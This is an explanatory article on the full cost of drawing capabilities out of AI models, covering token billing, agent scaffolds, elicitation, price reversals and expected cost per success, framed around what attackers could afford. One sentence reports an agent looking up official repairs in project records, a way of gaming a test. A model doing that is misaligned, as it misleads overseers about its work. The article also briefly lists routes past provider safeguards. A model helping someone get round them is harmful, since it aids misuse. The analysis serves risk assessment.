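# Measuring what it costs to draw a capability out of an AI model

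## What goes into the cost of getting an AI model to do a task?

A large language model is a program that has learned to read and write text from a great many examples. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text. Token prices are public and easy to compare. The total cost of a task is harder to find and compare, because it also depends on how many tokens the model uses, how often it fails, who checks the result, and how much work people had to do first to make the model useful. People who study the dangers of AI care about this total because it determines who can afford to do harm with a model.

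### Tokens and the bill

A token may be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, though the count can vary with the model and the language.

Providers publish prices per million tokens, with separate rates for different kinds of tokens. Input tokens are what the user sends, including the question, instructions and any documents. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost more. In late 2026, two of the strongest models on sale, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those rates, a 750-word question with a 750-word answer costs just under five cents.

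When a request repeats text that the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored work and charge less for that input: $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.20 for Fable 5.2. On most of the models in Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing a text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input rate and reading it back costs 0.1 times that normal rate, so caching saves money as soon as the text is reused once. Anthropic also halves its rates for batches of work that can wait and doubles them for Fable 5.2's fast mode.

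Current models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers usually bill these tokens as output even when they hide them from the user. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* puts the number at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. A sample usage record in the guide lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the user paid for about seven times as many output tokens as appeared in the answer. Users can adjust the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, and they can cap the total output. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the user pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible answer.

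### Agents and scaffolds

A single question and answer is the simple case. Longer jobs go to agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it chooses a step, uses a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reads what came back, and chooses the next step, until it finishes or gives up. The software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and keeps track of what has happened so far is the scaffold. (Both definitions follow the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from a network that joins nine countries and the European Union.)

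Agents are expensive because a typical scaffold resends the whole history to the model in every round, including the task, all the earlier steps and everything the tools returned. Suppose a job starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each round adds 2,000 more, 500 from the model and 1,500 from its tools. After 50 rounds the history is about 110,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.95 million tokens of input. Doubling the number of rounds would nearly quadruple that input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, the input for 50 rounds costs $23.60 without caching, or about $2.20, including storage charges, if the provider caches every repeated token. The model's output costs another $1.

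Real agents show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 software problems from real projects, four times each. The agents used on the order of a thousand times as many tokens as models answering a coding question or chatting about code, and input made up most of the bill even with caching. Smith (2026) compares the growing history to a snowball in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, an article for some of the researchers' Stanford lab.

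Tools and machine time also cost money. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that it hosts. In its example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, costs $0.705, made up of $0.25 for input, $0.375 for output and $0.08 for running time. Caching lowers the total to $0.525. The example assumes 50,000 input tokens, which is very little for an agent. Among the problems Bai and colleagues used, the most expensive took about seven million more tokens, on average, than the cheapest.

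### Elicitation

So far we have assumed that the model can do the task and that the user knows how to get it to. A first, low-effort attempt often fails for reasons that have little to do with the model's capabilities. The instructions may have been unclear, or the model may have had no way to run the code it wrote, hit its token limit, or refused. A tester who stops there will report that the model lacks a capability that a more patient tester may later find.

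Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, putting the model in an agent scaffold, and having several copies of it criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, is another technique, but it needs a kind of access that not every provider sells. OpenAI, for instance, has closed its fine-tuning service to new users.

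The institute cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation would have. That range comes from particular techniques on particular tasks, so it would be rash to apply it to any given model. Still, it is large enough that a test result means little unless we know how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability.

Testers can also tune their prompts too much. If they keep adjusting them on the questions used for the final score, they end up with a method that works well on those questions but few others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. It also points out that elicitation doesn't have to aim for the most a model can do. The right level depends on what the tester wants to know.

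For a hazardous capability, the tester wants to know what a particular kind of person could get out of the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which the developer should extrapolate from the resources it uses for elicitation to those "available to actors in threat models". The assessment gave that policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail about the resources the developer assumes those actors have. The request is fair, because an attacker's effort can't be quantified without specifying which attacker is meant and how much money and what skills they have.

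### The layers of cost

The full cost of drawing a capability out of a model has five parts. It excludes the developer's spending on training, because the developer has already paid for that and users contribute to it only through the price of tokens.

| Layer | What it includes | Who usually bears it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Tokens, tool charges, machine time | The user | Every attempt, failed or not |
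| Repeated attempts | More runs until one succeeds | The user | Again for each new success |
| Checking | Automatic tests, expert review, experiments | The user, or whoever relies on the result | For each candidate result |
| Setup | Writing prompts, building a scaffold, fine-tuning | Whoever does it first; others may copy it | Once |
| Access | Passing a provider's vetting, getting round its safeguards, or finding hardware for an open-weight model | The user; the developer pays for the safeguards | Mostly once, and again if the user loses access |

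One well-documented case includes most of these layers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how a team at Anthropic used a new model to search widely used software for unknown security flaws, so that its maintainers could repair them. In one project, the single attempt that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the team made about a thousand attempts, for a total of just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so the cost per success depends on which findings are counted as successes.

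Two attempts at the same task can differ widely in price. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used thirty times the tokens of another. The user finds out the price afterwards and pays it even if the agent fails.

Checking was cheap for the Anthropic team at first and then became expensive. An automatic tool can confirm whether a flaw of the kind they were mostly looking for is real. Another run of the model then filtered out reports that were true but trivial. The team sent the most serious reports to professional security contractors, who reviewed them by hand before anyone contacted the maintainers. The $20,000 covers the model runs, and Carlini and colleagues give no price for the contractors' time. An attacker might skip the manual review, having no reputation for accuracy to protect.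 In other fields, checking can be the larger part of the cost. No program can settle whether a newly designed molecule works, for example, so somebody has to make it and test it. A user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one must hire someone who can, or try the answer out.

Setup seems to have taken little work in this case. The scaffold consisted of an isolated computer, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, a one-paragraph prompt, and a step in which the model ranked files by how promising they were. But its builders had long experience with this kind of flaw and had used the same scaffold in earlier projects, so some of the setup work had already been done. Setup is also the layer that others can reuse most easily. A scaffold may take a skilled team months to build, but once they publish it, the next user can adopt it with almost no effort.

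The cost also depends on whether the user can get access to the model. Anthropic at first gave the model in this case, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and open-source developers, so the token price was irrelevant to everyone else. Models on general sale have safeguards, which are technical measures against harmful use. When Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cyber security or biology, they often pass it to a less capable model, although Anthropic lets security teams and life scientists apply for wider access. OpenAI sells a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved users at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the price of the general GPT-6 Astra. The doubled price would deter few serious attackers, but the need for approval would probably be a bigger obstacle. Someone the providers would reject can try to trick a model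 past its safeguards, borrow or steal an approved account, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone with the hardware to run and modify. Each of these takes time, skill or money that the list price doesn't include.

### Three kinds of measure

Researchers have tried to measure these costs in different ways. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected amount of money a user spends on attempts, including failed ones, to get one correct solution. Another measure counts the arithmetic operations that the computers carry out, so price changes by a provider do not affect it. The broadest measures cover the whole elicitation effort, including skilled labour, setup and the difficulty of getting access as well as the cost of running the model.

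For an ordinary business, the choice among them is mostly a matter of convenience. It matters more when the task is dangerous, because the cost can affect who is able to carry it out even when the model's capability is the same. If a harmful task costs a million dollars, only governments, large companies and a few rich criminal groups can afford it, and the authorities have some hope of watching them. If it costs a hundred dollars, almost anyone who wants to do harm can afford it.

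Actors differ in more than how much money they have. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users vary in their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and their access to computing power. A state intelligence service can build a scaffold once and spread the expense over hundreds of targets. A lone individual with $500 may be able to pay for plenty of attempts and still fail because they lack a scaffold or the knowledge to recognise a correct answer. If someone publishes the scaffold, or releases an open-weight model that doesn't need one, the same $500 may be enough, even though no provider has changed its prices.

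## Why does the price per token mislead?

To work out the bill for a task, a provider counts the tokens of each kind in every call to the model, multiplies each count by its rate and adds up the results:

bill = sum over all calls of (new input × input rate + text written to the cache × cache-write rate + text read from the cache × cache-read rate + output × output rate)

Output tokens include reasoning tokens, and any charges for tools and machine time are extra. The provider publishes its rates in advance, but nobody knows the token counts until the job is over, and they depend on the model as well as the task. A comparison of list prices therefore leaves out how many tokens each model uses.

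Suppose model A costs four times as much as model B for every kind of token. B is then cheaper for a task only if it uses fewer than four times as many tokens as A, and differences of that size are common. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics contest for American school students. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved a lottery problem by the same method, with written answers of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Output tokens cost $14 per million for GPT-5.2 and $3 per million for Gemini 3 Flash, so the output cost about 1.4 cents from GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents from Gemini 3 Flash.

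### Price reversals

Chen and colleagues tested how often this happens. They ran eight models on several sets of tasks and defined each model's list price as the sum of its input and output rates. They then compared every pair of models on each set of tasks to see whether the one with the lower list price cost more in total.

Chen and colleagues have released two versions of the paper, with different figures for how often reversals occur. The first, from March 2026, used nine sets of questions that a model answers in one go, and reported reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). The current version, from May 2026, uses twelve sets of tasks, including work for agents, and reports reversals in 32% of 336 comparisons. In the largest reversal, the model with the lower list price cost 28 times as much as the other. Across all the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cost 38% more than GPT-5.4, although its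 list price was 80% lower.

To find the cause, the March version recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens priced at zero. The average number of reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set of tasks, out of a possible 28. Agreement between the rankings by list price and by actual cost rose from 0.56 to 0.87 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. So most of the reversals came from differences in how much the models reasoned. The May version, which also covers agents, attributes the differences mainly to reasoning tokens and the number of rounds an agent takes. One model could take ten times as many rounds as another on the same task.

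The 28-fold reversal in the March version was between Gemini 3 Flash, which cost $219 on a set of 3,000 academic questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $8. Haiku was the only model that Chen and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off. The comparison is fair for a buyer, who can choose a model that doesn't reason, but it doesn't compare two reasoning models. Among the models that did reason, the largest reversal was about ninefold. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 on a set of short factual questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, at twice the list price, cost $41.

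Haiku also accounts for 25 of the 55 reversals in the March data. Another 16 come from two pairs of models whose list prices were within about 12% of each other, a gap so small that few buyers would expect it to show which model costs less to use. Without Haiku and these two pairs, 14 reversals remain in 171 comparisons, or 8%. For single questions, when two reasoning models had clearly different list prices, the one with the lower price usually did cost less. The higher share of reversals in the May version suggests that list price is a worse guide for agents.

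### Effort settings

The list price also stays the same when a user changes a model's effort setting, but the bill can change a great deal. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at their various effort levels on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. They compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every level, so that higher costs didn't reflect more success. On these tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

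Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the higher cost per task. On a set of software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at the highest level tested. The average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Because the agent resends its history with each call, the charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60, a little under half of the total increase. Some of the extra activity had little to do with careful thought. The agent looked up the official repair in the project's records on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest level.

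Turning reasoning off can cost more too. Without it, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the bill was 4.6 times as high. Sending the history another sixteen times cost much more than was saved on reasoning tokens.

Models generally solve more tasks at higher effort, but not always. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest effort level to its highest on a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per level, so some of this is chance. They also tried starting at the lowest level and moving up only when a check showed the attempt had failed. This did at least as well as always using the top level and cost less for most of the proprietary models, but it works only if the user has a cheap, reliable check.

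In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested a single model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 contest problems, calling it five times per problem at high effort and five times without specifying effort. The high-effort calls cost about one cent more (8.0 cents against 7.0), and Moon detected no difference in accuracy (139 correct answers out of 150 against 137).

According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 uses high effort when the user leaves the setting out, so both halves of the experiment should have had the same effort, and that cent is probably not the price of high effort. Moon always put the explicit request first in the queue, which may have affected the cost. A smaller comparison in the same paper did change the effort level. On five problems, GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.0 cent per call at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort, and got four right both times. Five problems are too few to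 show whether effort improves accuracy, but the fourfold difference in cost is well within the range that Sun and colleagues found.

### Tokenizers and caching

How much text a million tokens covers depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a new tokenizer can raise the bill while the list price stays the same. This happened with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the same input could produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) draws on data about what customers paid through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. It reports that usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 became 12% to 27% more expensive, except for short prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 later kept its predecessor's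 standard rates, but its tokenizer produced about 30% more tokens from the same text, which Willison calls effectively a 30% price increase.

The difference between companies can be larger. Playcode's *real price of frontier models*, a blog post by a software company, reports that Anthropic's newest tokenizer cut identical files into 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens as OpenAI's did. Playcode confirmed from its own bills in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 use this tokenizer. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, has the same input and output rates as GPT-6.2 Astra. If it also uses Fable 5.1's tokenizer, a program that costs a dollar to send to GPT-6.2 Astra might cost between $1.36 and $1.73 to send to Fable 5.2.

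Caching has the opposite effect, because it makes the real price of input much lower than the listed price. The best figures come from *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had up to eight hours to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Between 80% and 99% of the input tokens came from the cache. At the listed input price, the average run would have cost 3.2 times as much with Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.5 times as much with a DeepSeek model. An estimate of an agent's bill based on that price can therefore be almost ten times too high.

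The saving depends on how the agent works and what the provider charges for storage. Writing to the cache made up 74% of Fable 5.1's bill in that study, and most price comparisons leave out the rate for cache writes. Users who switch models mid-task also lose the benefit of the stored history, since one model can't use another's cache.

### A worked example

Two models from 2026 show how these effects combine. *DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) had models play a cooking game in which one model directs two cooks around a kitchen. The model gets a picture of the kitchen and written instructions, and the software calls it again whenever a cook finishes an action, fails or gets stuck. GPT-6 Astra's rates were all twice those of Claude Opus 5: $10 against $5 per million tokens of new input, $1 against $0.50 for cached input, and $50 against $25 for output. Both models ran at low effort.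 If they had used the same number of tokens, GPT-6 Astra would have cost twice as much per game.

| Version of the game | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Ratio of the bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, with a shared notebook | $5.41 | $4.61 | 1.17 |
| Full instructions, no notebook | $5.01 | $4.06 | 1.23 |
| Short instructions, no notebook | $3.32 | $1.93 | 1.72 |

In the main version, GPT-6 Astra cost only 17% more than Claude Opus 5, so Opus 5 must have used about 1.7 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Jiao and colleagues don't break this down, but two causes seem likely. First, Opus 5's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens, and each call included about 4,000 words of instructions. This would fit the last row of the table, where the instructions were only about 440 words long and the ratio of the bills was much closer to two. Second, Opus 5 had about 37 failed actions per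 game, compared with about 19 for GPT-6 Astra, and each failure led to another call.

The dollar figures are estimates from recorded tokens and list prices. Each model played each of the 20 kitchens only once per version, so another set of games would give somewhat different numbers. The list price ranked the two models correctly by cost per game, but it would mislead a buyer who cared about results, because GPT-6 Astra completed 28 orders in the main version and Opus 5 completed 7.

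### Identical calls with different bills

The cost of a call varies even when the model, settings and question stay the same. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 contest problems to three models six times. The longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case.

In a more extreme case from Moon's experiment, five identical calls to Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort on one problem cost from $0.0006 to $0.39, a ratio of about 600. The cheap calls gave wrong answers almost at once, and the expensive one worked the problem out. Moon picked this problem after seeing the results, so it shows that a spread this large is possible but not how common it is.

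The cost of a single call is therefore hard to forecast. Chen and colleagues found that forecasts based on the length of a question were off by 3.94 cents on average, barely better than the 3.98 cents from guessing each model's average cost. Looking up what similar questions had cost reduced the error to 3.06 cents. Bai and colleagues asked agents to estimate their own token use before they started on a software problem. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was never above 0.39. Human judgements of difficulty did not predict token use much better. About 7% of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they thought would take over an hour.

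This variation matters less to someone who makes many calls, because they can plan around the average. Chen and colleagues put the typical random variation in reasoning tokens at 29% of the average for a given question. Across 100 independent calls, the uncertainty in the average would shrink to about 3%. Someone who can afford only a few attempts has to allow for an expensive one.

### A correction for wordy models

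Averages are useful because some models consistently use more tokens than others. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved and on the 100 that none of them did, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from spending extra tokens on harder problems that GPT-5 gave up on.

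If the tendency is that stable, one measurement of it should be enough to correct the list price. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio called chattiness, which is a model's actual cost per query divided by what the query would have cost with the group's average number of output tokens. A value of 1.2 means that the model's long outputs make it 20% more expensive than it would be at the average length. Among eight models tested on requests to use software tools, the ratio ranged from 0.81 for GPT-5.3-chat to 1.20 for Kimi K2.5. These differences are much smaller than those in the price reversal study, probably because the outputs were short (GPT-5.3-chat wrote 71 tokens on average).

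However, chattiness corrects only for output. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had the lowest list price in the group but cost 23% more per query than GPT-5-nano, even though GPT-5-nano had the higher ratio (1.18 against 1.06). Input made up 86% of Qwen's cost. The two models had the same input price, but Qwen's input alone cost about as much as GPT-5-nano's input and output together. The ratio also depends on the kind of task and on which other models are in the group, so a value measured on short tool requests wouldn't apply to a long job by an agent. Agarwal and colleagues built a program to choose the cheapest suitable model for each request, and it used each model's average cost on past queries, which includes input.

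### When the token price is a good guide

List prices do explain most of the difference in cost when they are far enough apart. Tu and colleagues tested twelve models, one of them at two effort levels, and the average cost of a run ranged from $0.22 with the DeepSeek model to $65.91 with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Cost therefore varied 300-fold, while the number of input tokens varied only sevenfold. The DeepSeek model read 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra did at medium effort, but still cost about 2% as much. A buyer could have told from the price list alone which of the two was cheaper and roughly by how much.

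In the same experiment, the price per token also proved an unreliable guide when prices were closer. GPT-6 Astra's input and output rates were twice those of Claude Opus 5. With both at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra cost 1.8 times as much per run, close to what the rates would suggest. At medium effort it cost $9.59 per run, about a quarter of the $37.44 for Opus 5 at maximum effort. Tu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did no worse at medium effort than at maximum, so a user who knew this could have run the model with the higher list price for much less money.

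A lower price per token will probably save money only if the gap in price is larger than the expected gap in token use. Extra token use is very unlikely to offset a hundredfold difference in price, but it can easily offset a twofold or threefold one. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that, in tests of an earlier generation of models, open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple factual questions. This sometimes made the open-weight models more expensive per question, despite their lower price per token.

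The token price is also adequate for comparing costs when the token counts can hardly differ. If two companies rent out the same open-weight model with the same settings and caching, the lower rate should give the lower bill. This is mostly true as well for jobs such as sorting documents into categories, where the model reads a known amount of text and replies with a word or two without reasoning, if the tokenizers are similar. For long reasoning or agent work, a buyer choosing between similarly priced models would do better to run both on a sample of the real tasks and compare the bills.

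## How is the expected cost of one success calculated?

Expected cost per success combines the price of an attempt and the failure rate in a single number. Comparing two models by price per attempt is enough only if both succeed equally often. A model that costs $1 per attempt and fails nine times in ten costs more per success, on average, than one that costs $5 per attempt and always works.

### The formula

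Suppose an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, and the user keeps trying until one works. The user always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start with c less money. If E is the expected total, then

E = c + (1 − p) × E

and solving for E gives

E = c / p

At a success rate of 10%, for example, the user needs ten attempts on average and pays ten times the price of one. The derivation assumes that p stays the same and that earlier failures don't affect later attempts. Failures and successes can differ in cost, because c is the average over both.

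Nobody knows c and p exactly, so testers estimate c/p by running many attempts and dividing the total cost by the number of successes.

Erol and colleagues introduced this ratio for language models in April 2025 under the name cost-of-pass. The idea is older. Researchers who compare optimisation programs, which search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, have used it since the 1990s, with computing steps in place of dollars. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, write it in a form that shows where the money goes:

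E = average cost of a successful attempt + (1 − p)/p × average cost of a failed attempt

Here (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success.

Under this formula, a technique that raises a model's score can still make each success more expensive if it raises c by a larger factor than p. For example, taking the majority answer from three attempts triples c, so it lowers the cost per success only if it more than triples p. That is impossible if p is already above one third. Erol and colleagues tried voting with three and four attempts on six sets of problems, and it saved no money on any of them.

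### Two hacking challenges

In its December 2025 article *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber security risks, proposed the measure for judging danger. Irregular argues that a 1% success rate can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker who pays $1 per attempt can expect to succeed for about $100. The article gives results for one strong model on two of Irregular's own challenges. One required the model to exploit a mistake in how a system used cryptography. The other required it to break in through a publicly known flaw and move from machine to machine inside a network.

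| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

For the cryptography challenge, the expected cost of one success is $3.81 / 0.017, or $224, which covers about 59 runs. The successful run costs $2.87, and about 58 failures account for the other $221. Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run often continues to its limit. As with the $50 run that Carlini and colleagues reported, an attacker can't tell which run will be the $2.87 success until it has finished.

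Dividing the cost of a successful run by the success rate gives a measure called SP1, which, as *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out, treats failures as if they cost the same as successes. For Irregular's challenges, SP1 would be $169 for the cryptography challenge, which is about a quarter too low, and $172 for the network challenge, which is less than a fifth of the true figure. The network challenge would therefore look as cheap as the cryptography challenge.

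Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the chance of success is slim but the expected cost of one success is manageable. Its figures show what an attacker would pay, but it gives no price for hiring a human hacker to do the same work, so they don't show how much the attacker would save by using the model.

The AI Security Institute has since recommended the measure in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and Irregular has used it to compare successive OpenAI models. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 solved more of one set of challenges than GPT-5.4 and cost less per success.

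### Budgeting for bad luck

An attacker who sets aside exactly the expected cost has a good chance of ending up with nothing. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the cryptography challenge, $224 pays for about 59 runs, and 59 runs all fail 36% of the time. Greater certainty costs more:

| Chance of at least one success | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
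|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 runs, $156 | 17 runs, $683 |
| 90% | 135 runs, $514 | 55 runs, $2,210 |
| 99% | 269 runs, $1,025 | 109 runs, $4,380 |

When p is small, a 90% chance of success always takes about 2.3 times the expected cost, and a 99% chance about 4.6 times.

A lucky person can also succeed for less than the expected cost, and this matters more for judging danger. Someone with $100 can pay for 26 runs at the cryptography challenge, which gives them a 36% chance of success. If a thousand people each had $100 to spend on it, about 360 of them would succeed. The expected cost of $224 is therefore not the smallest budget that makes the task possible.

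The average is more useful to someone who wants many successes. A group that needs 100 successes, against 100 similar systems, should expect to spend about $22,400, and the total will usually fall within 20% of that.

Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this kind of risk. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, and another costs $100 and always succeeds. Both have an expected cost of $100 per success. A careful buyer would prefer the reliable model, since reaching a 90% chance of success with the other costs $230. But a person with only $10 can't afford the reliable model, and has almost a 10% chance of success with the unreliable one.

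### Averaging over several tasks

Testers often want one figure for a whole set of tasks, but dividing the total cost by the total number of successes can be badly misleading. If an easy task and a hard task each cost $1 per attempt, and their success rates are 50% and 1%, the easy task costs $2 per success and the hard one $100. A tester who attempts each task once spends $2 and can expect 0.51 successes, or $3.92 per success. This is far below the cost of a success on the hard task because 98% of the expected successes come from the easy one.

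Averaging the two costs instead gives $51. This is the right figure for someone who needs both tasks done, since the total is $102, but it isn't the cost of either one. Hansen and colleagues warn that one unusually hard problem will dominate such an average, so they don't average run times across different kinds of problem. To show whether an attacker can afford one particular hazardous task, the tester has to report that task's cost separately.

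Pooled figures are nevertheless common. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line jobs, the cost per solved task ranges from $19 for a model called Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task, so it must have solved about one in five. It may be a bargain for those tasks, but each task it failed added only $3.71 to its total. A buyer therefore can't use the $19 figure to estimate the cost of solving one of the failed tasks, if the model can solve them at all.

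Success rates do differ this much between real tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models try each of 507 office jobs, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts. If that had been its success rate on every job, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of the jobs, but it did so on 47.5%. It must have succeeded almost every time on many jobs and hardly ever on others, so 66.5% would be the wrong value of p for most jobs.

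In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when models attempted 128 mathematics problems and when people tried to get them to answer 159 harmful requests. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improves much more slowly because a small share have tiny success rates and stay unsolved even after a great many attempts. Extrapolating from the average would therefore overestimate success on the hardest problems and underestimate it on most of the others.

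### A human expert as the fallback

Averaging task by task gives an infinite cost if a model never solves one of the tasks, because its estimated p for that task is zero and the cost per success is therefore infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this with the frontier cost-of-pass, which takes the cheapest option for each problem among the available models and a human expert. They assume that a qualified expert always gets the answer right, so the expert's cost per success is the fee. They estimated the fees from typical pay and working time: $58 for a graduate-level science question, $20 for a problem from a difficult school mathematics contest, and two cents for adding a pair of two-digit numbers.

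They also calculated the figure for each model separately, with only that model and the expert available. This changes which models look good. On the contest problems, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest cost, at $2.03 per problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came to $15.33 even though its attempts cost about a hundredth as much, because the expert so often had to solve the problem instead.

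Most of the $2.03 also comes from experts' fees. An attempt by o3-mini cost about two cents. If the model failed completely on one problem in ten, and an expert solved those for $20 each, the fees alone would add $2.00 to the average. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages and the same model price, o3-mini's figure fell to $0.49.

The frontier version therefore measures how much a buyer saves by using models wherever they are cheaper than people. This measure makes sense for a business, but it is harder to apply to a hazardous task, because many experts would refuse to do the task at any price and might report whoever asked. A malicious user who can't hire an expert has to pay the cost of using models alone, which for some tasks may be more than anyone can afford.

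### When nothing succeeds

If no run succeeds, the expected cost of one success can't be calculated, because total spending would be divided by zero. Irregular takes this result to mean that the task is probably beyond the model's capability. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will also usually fail every run in a test of a hundred.

The tester can still put a lower limit on the cost. If the true success rate is p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, provided n is above about 30. If the success rate were higher than that, the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. So with 95% confidence p is below 3/n, and the expected cost per success is at least

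c / (3/n) = (n × c) / 3

which is a third of the money the tester has spent.

A task still unsolved after $10,000 of testing is very different from one abandoned after $2, as Irregular points out. By this rule, the expected cost of one success is at least about $3,300 for the first task and at least 67 cents for the second. To show that a task costs more than $1,000 per success, testers must spend about $3,000 without a success, and to show that it costs more than $1 million, they must spend about $3 million. Testing can therefore show fairly cheaply that a task is too expensive for attackers with little money, but it can seldom show this for rich ones. The limit applies only to the model and scaffold tested, and somebody with a better scaffold might pay less.

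Small tests can easily miss a real capability. At the 1.7% success rate in Irregular's cryptography challenge, a tester who made 100 runs would have an 18% chance of seeing no successes. Erol and colleagues made only eight attempts per problem, and eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. For a problem that o3-mini failed eight times, the true cost could be as little as six or seven cents, while the frontier calculation uses the full $20 for an expert. Their published error margins don't solve this because they come from resampling the recorded attempts, which can drop a rare success but can't produce one from eight failures.

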